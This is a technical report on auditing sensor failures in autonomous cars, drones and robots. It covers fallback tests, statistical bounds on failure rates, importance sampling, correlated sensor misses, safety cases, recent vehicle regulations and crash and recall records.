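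None of this proves that Tesla's old radar would have prevented the nine crashes. The title of the internal document "Radar Saves Us" doesn't prove it either, and the document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations cameras miss, but this is a guess. A fair test would fit a modern radar to the same car, drive it through measured fog, glare and dust, and count missed objects and false detections with and without the radar. An auditor shouldn't fail a car just because it lacks radar. A camera-only car can meet the same criterion if it reliably detects fog and slows down enough, though the evidence so far suggests that FSD did not.

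### Testing what the machine does next

A correct alarm is useful only if the machine then responds safely. The fallback, the manoeuvre that brings the machine to a safer state, often relies on the same degraded sensors that triggered it. Auditors should therefore trigger the fallback at difficult moments, such as halfway through a lane change, and keep the sensors degraded until the machine has stopped.

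A car's simplest fallback is to stop in its lane, because this needs little information about the surroundings. That is often acceptable on a slow street. On a motorway in fog with 100 metres of visibility, a driver approaching at 30 m/s sees the stopped car from 100 metres away at best, travels 45 metres before braking, and hits it at about 15 m/s. At 20 m/s, the same driver would stop with 37 metres to spare. In two fatal US crashes, a Tesla had stopped in a live motorway lane, though the public record doesn't explain why.

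Pulling over avoids this danger but relies more on the sensors. A car slowing from 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop, and it has to find a free shoulder and check for traffic beside it. On a closed track, the auditor can cover the front camera while a soft target occupies the next lane, then repeat the test where there is no shoulder. The car passes if it avoids the target, stops outside the traffic lane where that is possible, and turns on its hazard lights. In a supervised car, some runs need a driver who ignores the alert, so that the car has to act alone.

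A drone can't just stop, because it has to keep flying until it lands. If it loses satellite positioning and has no usable camera, it depends on inertial sensors. With the tilt error of a tenth of a degree used earlier, it drifts almost 8 metres during a 30-second descent from 60 metres at 2 m/s. That may be fine over a field but not next to a road or a crowd. The auditor can switch off positioning at different heights over an empty area, measure how far from the intended spot the drone lands, and repeat the test in wind and with a low battery. In case an inertial sensor fails, a quadrotor needs a spare or a parachute.

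Industrial robots usually have a protective stop, which halts the robot until it is safe to continue. The test should use the heaviest load and the highest speed, since both make the robot take longer to stop. For the warehouse cart with a smeared camera window, slowing down may be enough. At half speed, it needs to detect a person from only 1.7 metres away instead of 3.3. The auditor can check whether it still detects a person at that distance through the smear.

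Stopping a robot can also be dangerous. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing, and one that cuts power may drop what it is holding. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors switch off. The auditor should trigger the stop in the most dangerous position in each task, using a force sensor in place of a person's hand, and check that the robot releases the pressure, holds its load or lowers itself to the ground.

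Finally, the auditor should let the sensor recover and check how the machine resumes. If glare flickers through trees, a car that returns to full speed after every clear frame will speed up and brake repeatedly. A robot that restarts the moment its camera clears could hit someone who has come closer to see why it stopped. The machine should wait until the sensor has worked steadily for some time, and after a protective stop near people, a person should confirm that the area is clear before the machine restarts.

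## Bounding how often sensing failures cause harm

A car that passes every test may still fail in use. Auditors can rarely measure the failure rate directly, but they can often calculate an upper limit for it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of p at which such a clean record becomes implausible, and by convention draws the line at 5%:

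(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The 3/n figure is an upper limit at 95% confidence, not an estimate, and the true probability may be far lower.

The fog row of the sample test matrix has 30 runs. If all of them are clean, the limit is 3/30, or 10% (9.5% without the approximation). Only ten of those runs are at 24 m/s, the hardest speed, and for that speed alone the limit is 26%. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean runs, or 500 hours of testing at ten minutes per run. The limit also applies only to approaches like those tested, so 30 runs towards the same dummy on the same track provide no limit for a dark trailer on a bend.

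*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road deaths. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. If one person died, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7 and the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of only setting an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

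The rate of less severe harm takes fewer miles to bound because such harm is more common. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury are enough. The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to 64 million. An auditor should ask which level a developer has used.

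Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo now reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. But a company can only collect that many miles after putting its cars on public roads, so it can't use those miles to justify its first deployment.

### Exposure times conditional harm

Auditors can get further by splitting the rate into two parts:

rate of harm = rate of the condition × probability of harm in that condition.

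Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in front of a low sun once per 10,000 km, or 100 times per million km. The auditor stages this situation 1,000 times, mostly in simulation, and 20 runs end in a collision. The estimated rate is 100 × 2%, or 2 collisions per million km. This result is consistent with a true collision share of about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the interval for the rate is about 1.2 to 3.1 collisions per million km. Observing 20 such collisions on the road would take about 10 million km of driving.

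That interval treats the exposure, once per 10,000 km, as exact. If that figure comes from only four such encounters in 40,000 km of recordings, the true exposure could be anywhere from about a quarter of it to two and a half times as high. Even if the 2% were exactly right, the rate could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.1 per million km.

The exposure estimate is often the weakest part of the calculation, and more test runs don't improve it. Weather stations record fog at the station, not on the road. A fleet's own logs may leave out the cases that matter most, because a car that doesn't detect glare won't record it. The fleet may also drive mostly in a sunny city, so its logs may not represent conditions elsewhere.

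How often conditions occur together is even harder to estimate. If 1% of driving is in fog and a car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once per 100,000 km, it would meet one in fog once per 10 million km if the two were independent. But fog causes crashes, and crashes leave stopped vehicles in the road. If stopped vehicles are five times as common in fog as they are overall, the true figure is once per 2 million km.

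*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW extended this calculation for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The extended calculation multiplies the rate of a scenario by the probabilities that the system behaves dangerously, that this leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. In an example with invented numbers, a vehicle from the next lane sticks out into the car's lane once every 50 hours. A simulation gives a 56-in-a-million chance of a severe or fatal injury per encounter. The result is 1.1 such injuries per million hours, more than seven times the example's rate for human drivers.

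The simulation also showed that the risk came from higher speeds, at which the sensors detected the vehicle later and the car needed more room to stop. More precise braking would hardly have helped. The remedy was to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

The formula fits phantom objects less well because they can appear at any time, so there is no encounter to count. For such failures, Werling and colleagues multiply the share of driving time spent in a condition by the number of failures per hour in that condition.

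The count of failures can be unreliable as well. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, someone has to reconstruct whether the car would have crashed without braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record four failures without their type, so an assessor couldn't rule out that all four were missed dangers. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

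### Importance sampling

Simulations that copy normal traffic waste most of their runs on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate. The estimated crash probability per run is

(1/n) × Σ w(x) c(x), with w(x) = r(x)/t(x).

The sum covers all n runs. For a run in situation x, c(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, r(x) is the probability of that situation on the road, and t(x) is its probability in the test.

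Suppose 0.1% of drives are in dense fog, but the tester puts fog in half of 10,000 simulated drives. Each foggy crash then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of the 5,000 foggy drives end in a crash and no clear ones do, the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, or 20 crashes per million drives. With fog at its natural frequency, 10,000 simulated drives would include about ten in fog and probably no crashes.

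*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated drivers around the tested car to make dangerous moves at selected moments. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway, the car crashed in about one test in 300, compared with one in 6 million in normal traffic, so each crash was given an average weight of about 1/20,000 when estimating the normal crash rate. The method needed about 91,000 tests to reach a precision that would otherwise have taken 190 million.

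The study varied how other people drive, not what the sensors detect, so the gain may differ when fog or dirt impairs the sensors. The weights also require r(x), the natural frequency of each situation, which is the exposure problem again. They also require t(x), the probability that the test picks each situation, so auditors can't calculate a rate from the hazards a search tool finds in simulation unless the tool records how likely it was to pick each case.

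Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong estimate without warning. In the 2023 study, one version of the training caused the simulated car to crash more and more often, but its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen when the test concentrates on one kind of failure and misses another.

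Their proof also applies to a misaligned sensor. Suppose the misalignment follows a normal distribution, and the car crashes if it exceeds four standard deviations to the right or three to the left. The tester knows only about the danger on the right, so they draw samples centered on four standard deviations to the right. Each sample then has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of landing beyond three on the left, so the estimate settles at 32 crashes per million, while the true figure is about 1,380. Because the samples agree with one another, the usual error calculation makes the estimate look precise.

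As a precaution, auditors can draw some of the runs from the natural distribution. In this example, 10,000 such runs would include about 14 crashes on the left. This works only if the missed failures are fairly common. Arief and colleagues propose drawing a boundary that is certain to enclose all the failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate instead of an estimate. Their guarantee assumes that anything more extreme than a failing case also fails. Sensors can break this assumption, because a blacked-out camera may trigger a safe stop while a blurred one does not.

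### Two sensors are rarely independent

If two sensors each miss one hazard in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. If 5% of each sensor's misses instead come from a cause that affects both, such as ice on a shared window, that cause alone produces 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 joint misses per million hazards. The remaining misses coincide by chance at a rate of (0.95 × 0.001)², which adds about 0.9 per million. The total is about 51 joint misses per million hazards, 51 times the rate for independent sensors.

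Adding a third sensor behind the same icy window would remove most of the 0.9 but none of the 50. The auditor should therefore look for shared causes before giving a developer credit for extra sensors.

Two sensors can also miss the same hazards when a shared condition makes both less reliable without blinding either. Suppose 1% of hazards occur in fog, and each sensor misses 5% of those but only one in 1,000 hazards overall. Even if the misses within the fog are independent, both sensors miss 0.05², or 0.25%, of the foggy hazards. That is about 25 joint misses per million hazards overall, 25 times the number you would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

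Werling and colleagues show how much less test data is needed if sensors fail independently. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. To avoid an estimate of zero, they add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss rates of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the pedestrian in about 11 encounters per million, so the car doesn't brake. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

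However, 1,000 encounters are too few to show that the misses are independent. If a shared cause blinded two sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the true rate of joint misses would be about 111 per million, but there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such case in 1,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that the rate is at most 11 per million takes about 270,000 encounters without a joint miss. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that failures are usually too rare to measure such dependence. As a plausible example of it, they describe radar and lidar both struggling to distinguish a stationary object from its background.

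The argument that sensors fail independently relies mainly on physics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that radar and cameras fail for different reasons. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but says they make the camera miss objects and the lidar detect objects that aren't there, so the two rarely make the same mistake. This is only partly right, because fog also shortens a lidar's range, so both sensors can miss the same distant truck.

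Software can also add shared errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that separate neural networks made correlated errors even when they used different data, though its experiments did not compare physically different sensors. Possenti and colleagues note that the timing and calibration faults described earlier can also defeat redundancy.

### A model of perception and planning failures

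*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* combines exposure and failures over a year of driving. The 2025 model puts the car in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. The rates of switching between states come from recordings of human drivers. The model assumes that the time until each switch follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of a switch doesn't depend on how long the car has been in its current state.

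An accident can happen only while the car has to brake. It happens either because perception misses the hazard or because the driving policy (the planner and its safety monitor) responds badly to a hazard that perception has found. The table shows the results over 9,100 hours, about a year of non-stop driving, when only one of the two can fail.

| What can fail | Assumed failures | Serious accident | Minor accident |
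|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Driving policy | 10 per million hours spent braking | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

The paper concludes that safety depends far more on the driving policy than on perception. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because one input is given per hazard and the other per hour, so readers can't tell whether the driving policy or perception had the stricter assumption.

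A rough count suggests that the model's assumptions about perception failures are very lenient. In the recordings, a car driving fast between intersections typically had to brake again within about 20 seconds. At that rate, a year of driving would include about a million hazards, and the perception system would miss about 1,000 of them. If the total probability of an accident in that year is about 0.2%, only one missed hazard in roughly 500,000 leads to an accident.

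This result depends partly on the assumptions that perception finds every overlooked hazard after a short delay, averaging between 0.8 and 2.9 seconds, and that no accident happens before then. But in the earlier fog example, a car travelling at 20 m/s could safely miss the truck for only 0.9 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the accident rates in their model may be impossible to measure accurately, and they vary uncertain values to see which ones matter. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure next, or how to divide the allowed failures between perception and planning, than for predicting accidents.

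### Attacks have no natural frequency

Unlike fog, attacks may become more common because a car handles them badly. If a fleet drives 100 million km without a lidar attack, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of three attacks per 100 million km, but this bound applies to future driving only if attackers keep behaving as they did before.

Auditors can instead assume that an attack takes place and put an upper bound on the damage. They start with the probability that the strongest known attack causes a collision, which they should measure at the attacker's best settings rather than as an average. If an attack always works from one roadside position and never from nine others, its average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows the right position succeeds every time. Thirty failed attempts with one attack method put an upper bound on the success rate of that method only.

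The damage also depends on how many machines one device can reach before someone intervenes. Suppose 40 robotaxis pass a roadside device every hour and 5% of them crash. If the operator takes half an hour after the first crash to stop or reroute the fleet, 20 more cars pass and the expected number of further crashes is one. If the operator responds in six minutes, only four cars pass and the expected number falls to 0.2, without any change to the sensors.

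Auditors can also calculate the attack rate at which the risk becomes unacceptable. If the safety target allows one collision per 10 million km and half of all attacked cars crash, one attacked car per 5 million km is enough for attacks alone to use up the allowance. The auditor can then use the feasibility ratings from the threat analysis to judge whether that many attacks are plausible. That judgment is easier to defend than an invented attack frequency.

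### What survives a software update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test data can support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them. It says data from earlier versions are probably unusable for machine-learned parts, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed inside the model. For example, a retrained detector may find more pedestrians overall but fewer in the rain.

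Frequent updates limit what road mileage can prove, because the count starts again from zero with each new version. If a fleet drives 10 million km between updates without a serious crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 serious crashes per million km for that version. At that pace, no version would reach the 443 million km needed for the fatality rate.

Discarding all the old evidence seems too strict, especially after a small change. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take earlier knowledge into account. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as 80% confidence that the failure probability is below some value. The method then gives the least favourable result across all probability distributions that fit those beliefs.

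*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In the example, the assessor starts 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the failure probability in summer is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this confidence to 89.9%.

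The winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario helps less than the last. Most of the final confidence existed before any testing, so the auditor should most closely examine the reasons for the initial 80%. The example also assumes the software stays the same. Weather records can support the belief that summer is no worse than winter, but showing that a retrained network is no worse than the old one requires new tests.

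Measuring exposure separately from the probability of harm saves some of this work. A software update doesn't change how common fog is, so the exposure figures remain valid as long as the car drives on the same roads. The auditor has to measure the probability of harm again, but can do much of this by running the new software on the old recordings and simulations.

Developers can also release an update in stages, first to a few cars and then to more. Salako and Muhammad describe research that uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how far each stage may go. Without other evidence, the stages have to grow slowly. If the first cars drive 100,000 km without a crash, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as three crashes per 100,000 km, and a second stage of a million km could bring up to 30 crashes.

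## Judging the file: safety cases, approval rules and reports from the road

By the end of an assessment, an auditor may have test logs, simulation results, failure rates and thousands of pages from the developer. A safety case is supposed to connect them. It breaks "the car is acceptably safe" into smaller claims, gives an argument for each one, and points to the evidence behind it. Much of the auditor's work is finding places where the evidence supports something slightly different from the claim.

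### A claim about fog

Suppose a developer claims that its car won't hit a stopped vehicle on a motorway in fog with visibility down to 200 metres. The argument is that the car recognises the fog, slows to 25 m/s, and detects the vehicle 70 metres away. With a half-second delay and hard braking, it needs 65 metres to stop. The file contains this evidence:

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
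| The lidar detects the vehicle at 70 m | Measurements in a fog chamber |
| The car recognises the fog and slows down | Alarms in 96 of 100 foggy recordings |
| The car stops in time | 30 track runs without a collision |
| The whole claim | 10 million km on public roads without a crash in fog |

The auditor starts by checking the 70-metre range from the earlier fog calculation, which depended on the 5% definition of visibility. If the operating domain uses the 2% definition, the range is 61 metres and the car hits the truck at about 24 km/h.

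The lidar's range also depends on how much light the target reflects. Suppose the developer measured the clear-air range of 200 metres on a panel that reflects 80% of the laser light. A dark, dirty truck may reflect only 10%, so its echo is one-eighth as strong and the clear-air range falls to 71 metres. In the fog, it falls to 35 metres. The car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at less than 18 m/s. The truck's reflectors would return far more light, unless they are dirty too.

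The fog alarm failed in four of 100 recordings, and with a sample this small the true failure rate could be as high as 9%. When the alarm fails, the car enters the fog at full speed. The auditor should also ask whether the developer tuned the alarm on the same recordings, because that would make the 96% success rate too optimistic.

The 30 track runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%, and the result applies only to the software version used in those runs. The road mileage is the weakest evidence, although it looks like the strongest. If a car meets a stopped vehicle in fog once per 2 million km, as in the earlier example, 10 million km include about five such encounters. Five encounters without a crash are consistent with a crash probability of up to 45% per encounter.

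If the developer replies that radar would find the truck anyway, they may well be right, but the argument should then include radar and the evidence for it. Many radar systems filter out stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges, and the same filter can remove a stopped truck.

The claim would still fail if the developer restricted the domain to lighter fog. This lidar needs visibility of nearly 3 kilometres to detect the dark truck at 65 metres, and air that clear doesn't count as fog. The developer has to lower the speed, fit a better lidar or show that another sensor can detect the truck at that distance in fog.

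### Standards for the file

Three documents describe what such a file should contain. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is mostly a long list of topics a safety case has to address, including sensor degradation, machine learning and causes that disable several sensors at once. The developer has to respond to each item or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard calls for an independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the developer.

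ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the component, look for gaps in its data, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. The auditor would use it to check the fog claim by asking how many stopped trucks in fog the training data contain, and whether the test recordings come from different drives.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of whole automated driving systems. The parts of the fog claim have to fit together at this level: the lidar's range, the speed the planner chooses, and what the car does if the fog thickens.

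None of the three sets a minimum detection distance. A developer could follow all of them and still pick too short a distance, so the auditor has to do the stopping calculation independently.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two rules for automated driving with largely the same technical content. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains how they differ. Under UN Regulation No. 185, one country's authority approves a type of vehicle, and other participating countries recognise the approval. Countries write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, and it also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars.

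Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July gives them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, describes what manufacturers must do. They need a safety management system with regular independent audits, internal and external, and a safety case. They must also show that their simulations are credible and combine them with track and road tests. Authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable and may require demonstrations or more tests. Once the cars are on the road, manufacturers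 must monitor them and report safety problems.

The rules contain few numbers. A co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Under the draft's perception requirement, the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving. The manufacturer must also describe the weather and lighting in which the system is meant to work. For the fog claim, the developer therefore chooses the visibility limit and the detection distance, and has to defend both.

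Regulation No. 185 has a requirement on "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* doesn't distinguish between the three words and applies them to any failure in the system's ability to drive within its operating domain. Read literally, this includes a working lidar that can't detect a truck in fog the domain allows. However, the guidance lists only warnings from other vehicle systems, faults a driver would notice without a warning, and faults inside the driving system, so a developer could argue that the requirement doesn't cover fog.

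Under the rules, a fallback ends in a safer state called a "mitigated risk condition". A car must reach this state on its own if it has no user who can take over or if its user fails to respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed in October 2026 that a car should go straight to its fallback when there is too little time for a handover. This would matter in fog, where an inattentive driver may need an alert long before the lidar can detect a truck ahead.

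A British paper lists open questions about what a car should do and record after it leaves its operating domain. Another identifies requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment instructions. An auditor should therefore list every requirement that depends on sensors and check that someone is required to test each one.

A guidance document meant to settle many of these points covers driving during failures, the structure of a safety case and the evidence for each requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group submitted it to the UN forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026. The group aims for adoption in March 2027, so Regulation No. 185 could take effect about two months before its official guidance is adopted.

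Japan has raised concerns about reproducing the behaviour of end-to-end models and finding the cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the governments and companies that replied generally thought that Regulation No. 185 applies to these models in its current form, but also that finding causes is important. A developer whose model produces no object list therefore has to meet the same requirements with less evidence to show an auditor.

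### Approval before sale, or investigation afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate later. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is examining the data behind Tesla's certification, and how far the certification relied on Tesla's judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car.

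The agency acted quickly, but the cars were already carrying passengers. Outsiders can also learn little about sensing from the query, because no federal standard includes a test of whether a driverless car can detect a stopped truck in fog. Even if Tesla is right that its car meets every standard, the car could still drive too fast for its cameras to detect obstacles in time.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may include a chapter on safety cases. Comments are open until July 2027. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as law, though it may still influence regulators and companies.

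The EU requires approval before sale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines performance requirements and tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's documents and safety management. It also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.2 billion km at an average of 40 km/h, so an approval authority has to rely on other evidence.

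Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027. The act makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which gives auditors some protection against an incomplete file.

On 30 July 2026, China published its first mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves under some or most conditions. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards. New types of vehicle must comply from July 2027 and all types from July 2028. An assessor examines the safety case and carries out conformity tests, according to IGARR's *China* (2026), a summary by a certification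 consultancy.

Under the Chinese standard, a car's fallback should be to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a system that relies on a driver as backup can be used again only after the driver has restarted the vehicle. The restart rule prevents a car from switching between stopping and driving as glare comes and goes, but it may also strand a car whose camera has recovered.

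### Robots: two kinds of reliability

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025. The new edition states requirements for safety functions, such as the protective stop, more explicitly. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on how hard a robot may press against a person, and adds cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could cause harm.

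Robot makers often design safety functions to a level called PL d, which allows at most one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. This limit does not cover people the robot overlooks while its hardware is working. If 20 people an hour walk in front of a robot and its camera software misses one in 1,000, the robot misses one person every 50 hours, which is 20,000 times the rate allowed for hardware failures.

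IEC TS 62998, a specification for sensors that protect people, addresses this gap. It covers newer sensors and sensor combinations that older standards don't. The developer has to state the conditions in which the sensor can be relied on, including weather and light, and the sensor has to indicate how much confidence to place in its output. An auditor can compare those conditions with the workplace, since a depth camera rated for indoor light may be useless beside a loading door in the evening sun.

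The warehouse cart from the earlier examples falls under another standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. Its fixed test uses cylinders in place of people. One is 20 centimetres thick and lies on the floor, and the other is 7 centimetres thick and stands upright, roughly like a leg. The test is easy to repeat and catches a cart that can't detect a leg. The auditor should also run the test with a smeared sensor window.

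### What crash reports contain

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at the time or in the 30 seconds before. The reports don't include mileage or near misses, and they rely on the company to describe the cause correctly.

California asks companies to report failures of the driving system as well as crashes. The state DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has nine cause codes for these failures, including hardware, software and weather, and a company may enter several codes for one event. If low sun blinds a camera and the software doesn't detect the problem, "weather" alone would be misleading, because the failure to detect it is a software problem. An auditor who counts the codes should therefore read a sample of the underlying logs.

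GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a proposal for the UN rules to also require reports of failures that didn't cause a crash. Manufacturers would report lost redundancy and any hardware failure that stops a system from doing the whole driving task. An earlier draft mentioned only failed actuators, such as brakes or steering motors, so the new wording extends the requirement to failed cameras.

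GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the regulation doesn't require a report when a car reaches its fallback state but has stopped somewhere unsafe. A car that stops in a live motorway lane might not appear in the data until someone hits it. The drafting group has left the choice of stopping place for its next phase of work.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

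Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm hired the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's technical report, published in January 2024, found that the car had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. One of the side cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software had stopped tracking her. The car finally stopped because of an unusual difference in wheel speeds.

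The fallback was therefore the dangerous part. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor collision, and it would have worked in a test with an empty road around the car. An auditor reading the safety case could have asked what evidence the car needs before it moves again after hitting something, and what happens if that evidence is wrong.

Road mileage was unlikely to reveal the problem in advance. In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had covered about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%.

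The crash also showed how unreliable a company's own report can be. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. It later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to submitting a false report. Omissions like this affect more than one case, because auditors use the same reports to estimate how often a failure occurs.

### What recalls add

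Recalls can reveal a weakness that isn't obvious from crash totals. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. Sixteen such collisions had occurred between 2022 and 2024, and nobody was hurt. Thin objects are hard for a lidar to detect. A chain 1 centimetre thick covers only 0.03 degrees at 20 metres, so it can fall between laser beams 0.1 degrees apart. It is unclear whether this caused Waymo's collisions, but an auditor of any lidar-based car could add a chain to the track tests for a few dollars.

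Waymo had finished updating the cars in December 2024, five months before the recall. The date of a recall therefore doesn't show when cars became safer. Recall counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that looks hard for problems may well have more recalls.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that could pass stopped school buses illegally. This fault is harder to assign to perception or planning. After a filmed incident in Atlanta, Waymo said the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. If so, a planner that treats any stopped school bus with caution would have helped, but better detection of those lights would not. To decide which part needs fixing, an auditor needs the object list from the moment the car chose to move, which a recall notice doesn't include.

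### Process audits or fixed tests

Regulators disagree about how much to rely on judging a developer's process and how much on tests with a fixed pass mark. One argument for judging the process is that no authority can test every combination of fog, dirt, speed and traffic. Another is that developers learn to pass fixed tests, as with the Honda that braked well for a dummy in standard clothes but didn't slow at all for one in reflective strips. A safety case can also accommodate different designs, such as camera-only cars.

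The argument against relying on safety cases is that they can look thorough and be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in the air, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service record. Developers whose vehicles have driven millions of kilometres without incident can easily make the same assumption.

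Fixed tests are much harder to dispute. If a car hits a stopped truck in measured fog at a speed its software chose, the claim is false, however good the document is. Outsiders can also repeat the test. The UN's older rule for motorway lane-keeping sets minimum detection ranges for given speeds, which shows that regulators can set numerical requirements for perception.

It is probably best to require both fixed tests and a safety case. A small set of fixed tests, with some details kept secret, would cover sensing problems that every car will meet, such as fog, darkness and a covered camera. The safety case would cover the rest. A requirement to stop in time at whatever speed the car chooses doesn't favour any sensor, so it avoids the usual objection that fixed numbers hold back new technology. The tests would also take a modest amount of time, judging by the 29 hours in the sample matrix.

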